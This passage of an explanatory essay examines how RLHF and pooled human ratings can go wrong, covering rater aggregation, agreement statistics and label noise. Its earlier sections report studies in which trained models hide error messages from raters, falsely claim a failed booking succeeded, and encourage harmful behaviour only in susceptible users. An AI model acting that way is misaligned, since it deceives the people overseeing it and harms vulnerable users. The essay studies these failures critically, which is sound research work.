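A model can also affect ratings by controlling what the rater sees. Someone who judges a coding agent may see only its log, and a chatbot's user may not see the web pages it read. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what RLHF rewards when raters see only part of what happened.

Let J be the true value of a policy, averaged over everything that might happen. Let J_obs be its apparent value, which is the average of what the rater would estimate from the visible evidence. Then

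$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

where E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates outcomes, and E⁻ is the average amount by which they underestimate them. Given unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF finds the policy with the highest J_obs. Lang and colleagues compare it with the policy that has the highest J, and define two ways in which it can go wrong.

A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the truly best policy, it makes the rater overestimate it more (a larger E⁺) and looks better to the rater (a higher J_obs). A policy shows overjustification if, compared with the best policy, it makes the rater underestimate it less (a smaller E⁻) but gives up real value (a lower J).

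Suppose that RLHF chooses a policy that looks better to the rater than the truly best one but is actually worse. Its J_obs is higher and its J is lower, so E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. That can happen only if E⁺ has gone up, E⁻ has gone down, or both. The chosen policy must therefore show deceptive inflation or overjustification. (The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same visible evidence.)

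Lang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has installed a graphics driver and could now try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The driver is worth 1 point and a working CUDA installation adds 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts another 1. The rater sees only the log. If the agent hides error messages, a failed attempt leaves the same log as stopping after the driver.

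If CUDA installs successfully half the time, a rater who sees a log that doesn't mention CUDA may think there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure. The value is 1 if the agent stopped and −5 if it hid a failure, so the rater values such a log at −2. Hiding errors then has a true value of ½ × 11 + ½ × (−5) = 3, but an apparent value of ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5. The right-hand columns of the table give the values when installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that an agent whose log doesn't mention CUDA hid a failure.

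| What the agent does after the driver | True value, trusting rater | Apparent value, trusting rater | True value, suspicious rater | Apparent value, suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the trusting rater, RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors, although logging them is better. This is called deceptive inflation. With the suspicious rater, the agent should stop, but the rater might then suspect it of hiding something. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to make an attempt that will probably fail, just so that the rater can see it. This is called overjustification, and it shows that making raters more suspicious can replace one bad behaviour with another.

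The rater in this model has fixed beliefs and never learns how the agent behaves. A real user who discovers one hidden failure will read the next silent log differently. If the rater were perfectly rational and knew exactly how the agent behaves, J_obs would equal J and the problem would disappear. We also can't predict from the theorem how large the loss will be in practice.

### Does RLHF make wrong answers more convincing?

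Wen and colleagues tested this directly, with about 150 hours of human evaluation on two tasks. In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five hired evaluators, including teachers, writers and students, had three minutes to judge an answer and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests.

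The researchers compared outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. For question answering, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they didn't have enough human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

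| Measure | Question answering, reward from judged arguments | Question answering, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in outputs approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptances, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved more of their outputs. Wen and colleagues report that the false acceptance rate rose by 24.1% for question answering and 18.3% for programming. These figures are percentage points; in relative terms, both rates rose by about 60%.

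To rule out other explanations, the researchers counted false acceptances only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Evaluators didn't know which version they were judging and never saw the same question twice. They didn't become lazier either, since they used the full three minutes on arguments and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, so a few gullible people didn't cause the result.

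The researchers also trained models with a reward for being correct. Accuracy improved, and false acceptances rose much less. In question answering, the smaller rise was partly because the reward did not improve the explanations, which often left evaluators unsure.

If the outputs had merely become harder to judge, false rejections should have risen too. We can estimate both kinds of error from the table by assuming that accuracy stayed the same. In programming, false acceptances rose by about 14 percentage points as a share of all outputs, while false rejections didn't change. With the Chatbot Arena reward, false acceptances rose by about 8 points and false rejections fell by 1. With the reward from judged arguments, false acceptances rose by about 11 points and false rejections by about 5, so greater difficulty may explain part of that result.

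The evaluators' comments suggest that before RLHF, the model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence when it argued for a wrong answer, and that afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented statistics more plausible. Its faulty programs also seem to have had more complicated logic and fewer of the obvious mistakes people look for first. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests, while the program the model wrote before RLHF passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

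I would be cautious about applying these results to other models.

The programming reward was a simple check that the researchers designed to imitate human judgments, and it contained no actual human judgments. It agreed with evaluators almost as well as they agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). But the model was trained to pass simple tests, so it is unsurprising that it got past people who wrote tests of that kind.

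The question-answering task has a more serious problem. In their summary of the training data, Wen and colleagues list the question and answer options as the policy's input, but not the passage. They also leave it out of the inputs they list for the reward model trained on judged arguments. If neither model saw the passage, the policy had no real evidence to quote and the reward model couldn't tell real quotations from invented ones. RLHF would then have had little to improve except persuasiveness. Repeating the experiment with the passage available to both models would test this.

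### Singling out susceptible users

The people in that experiment were trying to find the right answer, but ordinary users may click a thumbs-up just because the conversation pleased them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct talk with simulated users played by other language models, trained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the process.

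In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. This closely resembles deceptive inflation.

In another scenario, users asked for support with problems such as drug use. Some had a background description implying that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and they gave it good ratings when it encouraged the harmful behaviour. The others preferred sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while behaving normally with everyone else.

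A model can gain approval by giving harmful replies only to susceptible users, even if they are just 2% of all users. Suppose they approve 90% of harmful replies and 40% of sensible ones, while other users approve 10% and 80%. Giving everyone sensible replies earns an average approval of 79.2%, and giving everyone harmful replies earns 11.6%. Giving harmful replies to susceptible users and sensible replies to everyone else earns the most, 80.2%, though this is just one point more than giving everyone sensible replies. The targeting is also hard to notice, because a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible users.

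Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training. The models' private written reasoning contained some signs of strategic manipulation, but mostly it contained justifications for whatever training had rewarded.

The study's main weakness is that its users weren't real. Their descriptions also made the susceptible ones fairly easy to identify, and real people may give subtler clues. The experiment shows that this kind of training can teach a model to target susceptible users when the clues are available, but not how often this happens in commercial products.

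### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update, released on 24 and 25 April, not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

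The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to trust them, which it later called the wrong decision.

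OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that removes only the thumbs-based reward, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from that reward. It is clearer why the user test failed. If users approve of agreeable answers, asking more users whether they like the model won't reveal that it has become too agreeable.

### Do people prefer sycophantic systems?

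Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Naveed and Fain tested whether people also reward truthfulness in practice, using four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model: an "objective" version instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one instructed to be mildly sycophantic, one instructed to be strongly sycophantic, and a baseline with no special instructions. They assigned 200 people to discuss political topics with one of these versions and another 198 to get feedback from one on emails they had written.

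People rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the baseline. But they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the baseline. This suggests that users may penalise disagreement more than they reward extra flattery. A developer who trained on these ratings would have a reason to avoid the objective version, but little reason to make the baseline more sycophantic.

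The objective version's instructions also told it to point out flaws in people's reasoning and to hold its position when challenged. Participants may have disliked this manner more than the accuracy. The versions didn't differ significantly in the quality of the finished emails or in how often people changed their opinions.

Other experiments have found more harm. Naveed and Fain summarise one by Cheng and colleagues, in which sycophantic AI made people in personal conflicts more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. In another, by Rathje and colleagues, sycophantic political conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Bo and colleagues found that sycophantic help could keep people from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task.

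### Causes other than human feedback

Human feedback doesn't explain all sycophancy, and sometimes reduces it. Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 on replies to 266 common misconceptions. It scored a reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time, but the researchers had selected the agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts to be as convincing as possible. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored the correction higher. Even on the hardest misconceptions, the sycophantic reply scored higher only 45% of the time. The 95% figure may therefore reflect a preference for detail as much as for agreement.

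Selecting the best of up to 32 answers with this reward model also had mixed effects. The answers became less likely to adopt a user's mistaken belief or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback to what they liked. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so earlier training probably contributed. Sharma and colleagues point out that if the reward model had strongly penalised sycophancy, reinforcement learning should have removed it, but it didn't. How much training amplifies a slight preference depends on the optimisation pressure as well as on the raters.

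A model may also give a convincing wrong answer because it lacks the knowledge to give the right one. Wen and colleagues tried to detect faulty programs from a model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own RLHF-trained model. That model may have had no internal sign that its programs were wrong, or the method may not transfer from one model to another.

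Changing a model's instructions can help distinguish sycophancy from ignorance. Naveed and Fain asked GPT-5.4-mini questions about common misconceptions and then repeatedly challenged its answers. Under this pressure, the baseline version was right 59.6% of the time, and the version with objective instructions was right 81.9% of the time. Both versions use the same underlying model, so ignorance can't explain most of that difference.

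Developers can also introduce sycophancy without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using an AI judge whose scoring instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions.

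They also measured how 14 models responded to 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Conversations containing personal details also raised it, even when the conversations came from a different user, while long passages of neutral text lowered it slightly. The models received no further training during this test, so the added information alone caused the increase. Earlier training may still have taught them to agree more when given such information.

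## What pooling many raters removes and what it leaves

A developer who doubts one rater's judgment can ask several raters and go with the majority. Suppose nine raters compare the two flu answers, each has a 70% chance of picking the correct one, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least five of them are right is

$$P(\text{majority correct}) = \sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, 0.7^{k}\, 0.3^{9-k} \approx 0.90$$

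With 101 such raters, the majority is almost never wrong.

Now suppose that answer B's confident tone misleads all the raters in the same way, so that each picks the correct answer only 40% of the time. Adding raters then makes the majority less accurate. A majority of nine is right about 27% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved the general result in 1785. Suppose voters err independently and each has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, a larger group (with an odd number of voters) is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority vote, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If the chance is below one half, the probability approaches 0.

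Raters who work separately may still not be independent, like the two engineers who relied on the same agent's summary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists other common causes of error, such as shared concepts or a noisy room. If we consider only cases in which these causes are the same, such as comparisons where the wrong answer sounds more confident, the raters' errors may well be independent, but the raters may no longer be right more than half the time, as the theorem also requires.

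Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on three quarters of comparisons and 40% of the time on the remaining quarter, which are misleading. On average they are right 70% of the time, like the raters in the first example.

| Number of raters | Majority correct, no misleading comparisons | Majority correct, a quarter misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 75.5% |

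In the last column, the majority vote is less accurate with 101 raters than with nine, because a small group sometimes gets a misleading comparison right by luck and a large group hardly ever does. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches 75%, the share of comparisons on which most raters are right.

Adding less skilled raters can also lower accuracy. If an expert who is right 95% of the time is pooled with two independent novices who are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right only 82% of the time.

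### When a thousand raters count as 48

Raters who share an employer, a training session or a set of instructions may well make similar mistakes. Survey statisticians measure how much information such overlap costs with the design effect, which goes back to Leslie Kish. For N raters in clusters of n,

$$D = 1 + (n-1)\rho, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{D}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the answers of two raters in the same cluster, and N_eff is the number of independent raters who would give an equally precise estimate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example with 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 and a ρ of 0.1. The design effect is 20.9, so N_eff is about 48. The value of ρ is only an illustration, because nobody has directly measured it among preference raters.

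By the same formula, the effective number of raters would never exceed 50, however many people the company added to the same five clusters. Spreading the original 1,000 raters over 100 clusters of ten would raise it to about 526.

Correlation between raters makes the estimate less precise, while a shared bias shifts the estimate itself. When raters split about evenly, the standard error of the measured share is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 independent raters and 7.2 points with 48. If raters everywhere lean three points towards the warmer answer, perhaps because of the strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise, then 1,000 independent raters will give a precise estimate that is about three points off. Recruiting from more contractors reduces the effect of a habit peculiar to one contractor, but not of a habit they all share.

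Correlation between raters' errors has been easier to measure in AI judges than in humans. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The label chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones.

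The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If the models had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. Asking them to reason step by step before answering made their errors more correlated. Most of the models were from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may differ for current ones.

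Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, and suggests that the problem is specific to AI judges. But the comparison favours people, because it can't detect an error that most of them share. If most of the 100 annotators misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading becomes the correct label, and a model that reads the sentence properly is marked wrong.

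### What agreement statistics measure

Developers often judge the quality of labels by how well raters agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, like the kappa in the study of Setswana tweets, but it also allows for how often each rater uses each label:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P_o is the observed rate of agreement and P_e is the rate we would expect by chance. Suppose two overseers each approve 90% of an agent's commands. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the commands. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. The version used for the tweets, which bases P_e only on the number of labels, would give 0.8.

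Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and allows for missing labels. On a rating scale, it can count a five-point gap as worse than a one-point gap. Both statistics are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Neither formula accounts for which answer is correct, so a developer who hires on agreement alone can choose the less accurate raters. Two raters who always pick the longer of two answers agree perfectly, and their kappa is 1, but if the longer answer is correct half the time, they are right only 50% of the time. Two other raters read carefully and are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. They are both right on 64% of comparisons and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%, and their kappa is 0.36.

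Low agreement does show that something is wrong with at least some of the labels, or that the question has no single right answer.

### Estimating who is reliable without an answer key

A majority vote gives careful and careless raters the same weight. A developer can instead weight raters by reliability, even without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do this for medical records. They estimated the true answers and each observer's error rates together, repeatedly using each estimate to update the other.

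*DAiSEE* (2016) describes the method it used to label video clips for boredom and engagement. The method estimates the most likely true labels, uses them to compute each rater's error rates, and then uses those rates to improve the labels. It repeats these steps until little changes.

| Outputs | Dana | Emil | Fay | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 outputs | approves | approves | approves | sound |
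| 3 outputs | rejects | rejects | approves | faulty |
| 3 outputs | rejects | approves | rejects | faulty |
| 1 output | rejects | approves | approves | sound |

The majority verdicts serve as a first guess that six outputs are faulty and six are sound. The next step is to compute each rater's confusion matrix, which lists how often the rater gives each answer for each true label. If that guess is right, Dana rejects all six faulty outputs and one sound one, while Emil and Fay each reject three faulty outputs and no sound ones.

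Only Dana rejected the last output. The probability that an output is faulty and gets these three answers is ½ × 1 × ½ × ½ = 0.125. The probability that it is sound and gets the same answers is ½ × ⅙ × 1 × 1 = 0.083. The probability that this output is faulty is therefore 0.125/(0.125 + 0.083), or 60%. When we recompute the confusion matrices in the next round, it counts as 60% faulty and 40% sound. Its probability of being faulty rises to 83%, then 93%, and eventually nearly 100%. The other 11 verdicts don't change.

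The method overrules the majority because Emil and Fay often approve faulty outputs, which makes their approval weak evidence. But nobody has checked the last output, and Dana may have been wrong about it.

The main advantage of Dawid and Skene's method over majority vote is that it estimates raters' error rates separately for faulty and sound outputs. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested this with 12 simulated annotators, two of them deliberately unreliable, who missed true cases more often than they raised false alarms. With three labels per item, the method recovered 88.1% of the true labels, compared with 79.4% for majority vote.

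Majority voting fails when most raters share a bias. Suppose seven of the 12 outputs are faulty, and four of those seven are polished. Three of the five raters approve anything polished but otherwise judge correctly, and the other two judge all 12 correctly. The majority rejects the three plain faulty outputs but approves the four polished ones, along with the five sound outputs.

Judged against this first guess, the three biased raters seem to have made no mistakes, while the two accurate raters seem to have rejected four of nine sound outputs, a false rejection rate of 44%. Recomputing the labels with these error rates gives the same verdicts, so the loop stops. The two raters who were right on all 12 outputs therefore end up with worse estimated error rates than the three who were right on only eight. If the company then drops the two raters with the worst estimates, nobody will be left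 who notices polished faults.

*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes the method as "a popularity contest for labels". The method makes two assumptions close to Condorcet's, that raters err independently given the true label and that they are right more often than not. Without the second assumption, the votes would fit equally well if every estimated label were reversed.

*Snorkel* (2017) bounds the error rate under these assumptions for raters who are equally accurate on both labels. If n raters with average accuracy a each label every item, the error rate is at most exp(−2n(a − ½)²). With 100 raters, this bound is 0.03% when their average accuracy is 70% and 14% when it is 60%. The bound no longer applies when average accuracy falls below one half.

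With Kohli's panel of AI judges, whose errors were far from independent, the method scored 70.7% on one set of sentences, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On three other datasets, its score ranged from 0.1 percentage points below the majority vote to 0.8 above. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires an answer key, barely helped either.

### Careless raters and repeated questions

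Carelessness is easier to deal with than shared bias. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who considers a comparison properly with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. If a share p of attentive raters would choose answer A, the share of labels for A is

$$\eta\, p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

If p is 90% and η is 80%, answer A gets 82% of the labels. Its lead in score falls from 2.2 to 1.5, but the order of the two answers stays the same, as it did with the random slips in the flu example.

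A company may still want to know which raters are careless. It usually checks by having an expert label some of the same comparisons and counting how often each rater agrees. This works badly when the comparisons are close. If attentive people, including the expert, prefer one answer 60% of the time, a fully attentive rater agrees with the expert 52% of the time, and one who answers at random agrees 50% of the time. On three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even the best possible test needed between about 100 and 500 comparisons per rater to reach a reasonable error rate, which would take so much expert time that the company could have the experts do the labelling instead.

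Liu and colleagues propose showing the rater some comparisons twice. They assume that an attentive rater gives the same answer both times with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ is small. Over all repeated comparisons, the two answers match with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

If δ is 0.1, a fully attentive rater is consistent 95% of the time, one who pays attention 80% of the time is consistent 86% of the time, and one who flips coins 50% of the time. By a rough calculation, about 110 repeats would be enough to tell the first two apart with a 5% chance of error either way. Telling them apart by counting agreements with an expert would take about 440 comparisons, even if 90% of attentive people preferred the same answer.

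The advantage depends on δ staying small for close comparisons, where people may honestly change their minds. A consistency check also can't detect systematic error, so a rater who always picks the longer answer passes every time.

That becomes a bigger concern when raters' pay depends on these checks. Liu and colleagues also work out how a company could set such pay, and find that pay that rises steadily with the consistency rate approaches the ideal arrangement faster than a pass-or-fail bonus. But the easiest way to be perfectly consistent is to follow a simple rule, so paying for consistency could encourage raters to judge by length.

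### Answers with no opinion behind them

A rater may pay attention and still have no real view on which answer is better. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. Researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. People also form preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, which psychologists call constructed preferences. For example, a treatment with a 90% survival rate sounds better than one with a 10% death rate.

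Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out how many preference labels are of these kinds before deciding how to combine them. Random non-attitudes would mostly average out, like Liu's coin flips, but constructed preferences may not, because every rater sees the same wording.

They first looked at PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies. They found 44 cases where a person had scored the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. Four looked like confusion or careless reading, and one looked like a real opinion that had not settled.

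The 57% is a share of cases selected for inconsistency, so it doesn't mean that most PRISM ratings are non-attitudes. The classification is also partly circular, because the researchers counted a case as a non-attitude when they saw no plausible basis for a preference. They matched cases on the prompt, the reply and the model, but apparently not on the rest of the conversation. One person scored the same "You're welcome" message 100 and later 50, which might be sensible if the chatbot's advice had been good the first time and poor the second.

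In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people gave 15,000 ratings of how harmful 150 prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that they considered the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair were more than 30 points apart.

Two of the pairs show why we can't use individual inconsistency to predict what will remain after pooling. One pair was about how to look for weaknesses in an app, and 22% of people gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart. But the average ratings were 48 and 49, so these differences cancelled out. The other pair was about how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. A similar share of people, 24%, gave very different scores, but the averages were 80 and 65. Pooling a hundred raters didn't remove this effect of wording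 because it moved many of their scores in the same direction.

Ghafouri and colleagues take the reactor ratings as a sign of constructed preferences, but lack of knowledge could also explain them. One version of the prompt includes "ignoring alarms", which anyone can recognise as dangerous, while the other refers to manipulating boron levels and suppressing shutdown mechanisms. A rater who knows little about reactors may have a firm opinion about sabotage without realising that the second prompt is a request for it. That would be a factual mistake, and a short explanation of the prompt would help more than finding raters with firmer opinions.

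For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per rater. That is enough to catch someone who clicks at random, since they would match their earlier answers only about half the time. By the calculation above, it is far too few to identify a rater who is careless one time in five.

### Does filtering remove errors or people?

Some developers would respond to these findings by dropping the most inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this on the harm ratings, repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether the prompt scored above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

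The detailed results show a lower rate than 18.6%. Keeping only the more consistent half of the raters flipped the labels for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and keeping only the less consistent half flipped them for 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two. Some of these prompts were probably close to the cut-off, and their labels might also flip if a developer dropped half of the raters at random, so a random split would be a useful baseline.

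Their measure of inconsistency is also questionable. For this analysis they sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, relative to random selections of that person's ratings. They didn't compare repeated ratings of the same prompt. One rater might give 10 to a parent asking which household items to lock away and 90 to a request for methods of self-injury, while another gives both prompts 80 because both are about self-harm. By this measure the second rater is more consistent, even though the first is making a sensible distinction.

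The filter also favoured stricter raters, as the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the pooled ratings towards permissiveness. But if the measure counts careful distinctions as inconsistency, the filter may be removing people who judge each prompt on its details and keeping those who object to the whole topic. In both cases the filter would make the labels stricter, and the ratings alone can't show whether the stricter labels are more accurate.

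Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether inconsistent raters belonged to particular groups. Age, education, politics and similar traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. This is some reassurance that filtering out inconsistent raters wouldn't remove a demographic group, but it could still remove a point of view. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models.

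Researchers who study human label variation object to treating disagreement as a defect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarise some of this work. Barbara Plank has argued that variation between annotators is often informative. Aida Davani and colleagues found that models that track individual annotators' views can do better on subjective tasks than models trained on majority labels. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed "jury learning", which keeps dissenting views instead of merging them into a single label. *PluriHarms* supports this view of disagreement, since people's education and experience of toxic behaviour helped to explain how they disagreed about harm.

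Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a model can learn someone's individual preferences only if those preferences are stable. That is a fair point about the person who rated a greeting 10, 50 and 100, but it applies less to a rater who keeps giving the same unpopular answer. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that two raters may share the same values but understand the instructions differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and the other supportive. Consistency checks miss this kind of disagreement, which clearer instructions would resolve without removing any raters.

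*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how much disagreement is error. The researchers compared the labels in HH-RLHF with the scores of eight reward models. For 7% of the labels, all eight models scored the rejected answer higher than the one the rater chose. For another 19%, only one to three models scored the rater's choice higher. The researchers then had three new annotators judge 160 of the comparisons and explain their choices.

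When all eight models and most of the new annotators disagreed with the original label, Yeh and colleagues attributed the disagreement to mislabelling in 64% of cases. In one mislabelled case, a user who already liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other suggestions. The original rater preferred a reply that recommended board games again to one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together.

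Cases where the new annotators disagreed among themselves had very different causes. Only 2% came from mislabelling. In 37% the annotators had different thresholds for what was good enough, in 29% they used different criteria, and in 28% the question was a matter of taste. A developer who discards every comparison on which raters disagree would therefore mostly remove honest differences of judgement and very few mistakes.

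The sample was small, and the researchers sorted the causes by hand. The eight reward models may also share biases, as Kohli's judges did, so all eight agreeing is weaker evidence than it seems. The annotators' written explanations are more useful, because votes alone don't show whether a minority is accurate or has different values. If two raters out of nine reject the antibiotics answer and write that antibiotics don't act on viruses, a developer can check that claim.

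## Learning from wrong labels

Even after a company pools its raters' judgments and drops the careless raters, some of the labels it trains on will be wrong. The harm depends less on the number of wrong labels than on how they are distributed. A reward model can still learn which answers are better when two labels in five are wrong at random. But if only one in twenty is wrong and all the errors concern the same kind of answer, the model may learn the opposite of the truth about that kind.

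### Random flips

Suppose a share p of raters would choose answer A if nobody slipped, and a slip reverses each choice with probability ρ, whichever answer the rater meant. A recorded vote for A is either an intended A without a slip, with probability (1 − ρ)p, or an intended B with one, with probability ρ(1 − p). Adding these gives the observed share p̃, and rearranging recovers the true one:

$$\tilde p = (1-2\rho)\,p + \rho, \qquad p = \frac{\tilde p - \rho}{1-2\rho}$$

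If p is 0.8 and ρ is 0.2, the observed share is 0.68. The preference looks weaker but keeps its direction, and a developer who knows ρ can recover the 0.8. A developer who believes ρ is 0.1 would estimate 0.73, and one who believes it is 0.3 would estimate 0.95. Both misjudge the strength of the preference but still favour the right answer.

Random flips also make labels less informative. Estimating p to the same precision as without flips takes about four times as many labels when ρ is 0.2, nearly 40 times as many when it is 0.4, and nearly 4,000 times as many when it is 0.49.

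A bias, by contrast, can reverse the order of two answers. Suppose that 40% of raters would choose answer B on its merits, but its confident tone raises the share to 55%. Collecting more labels with the same bias only makes the estimate of 55% more precise. Correcting for random flips increases the error, since a ρ of 0.2 moves the estimate from 0.55 to 0.58, further from 0.40.

Slips can also reverse the order if they are more common in one direction. If the 60% of raters who mean to choose A slip 30% of the time, and the other 40% slip 5% of the time, A gets 44% of the votes. An interface that highlights B by default might have this effect.

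### How many wrong labels a learner can tolerate

*Learning from Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1987) showed that a learner can tolerate randomly flipped labels at any rate ρ below one half, provided some rule sorts every example correctly. A rule that is wrong on a share e of the examples disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e. If ρ is 0.4, the correct rule disagrees with 40% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong on a tenth of the examples disagrees with 42%. With enough examples, the learner can tell the two apart and keep the rule that disagrees least.

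The remaining disagreement is an estimate of ρ, so the learner needs no prior information about ρ except that it is below one half. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* points out that when ρ is exactly one half, every label is a coin flip and no amount of computation helps. Angluin and Laird also showed that finding the rule with the least disagreement can be computationally intractable, though efficient methods exist for some kinds of rule.

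Estimating ρ from preference labels is harder, because raters may disagree even when nobody slips. If 68% of labels favor A, it could be that 80% of raters prefer A and a fifth of the labels are flipped, or that 68% prefer A and nobody slips. Asking the same rater twice helps, since a random slip is unlikely to recur.

The limit is much lower for malicious noise, where an adversary replaces some of the examples and chooses the replacements to do the most damage. If the learner wants an error rate below ε, the share of malicious examples must stay below

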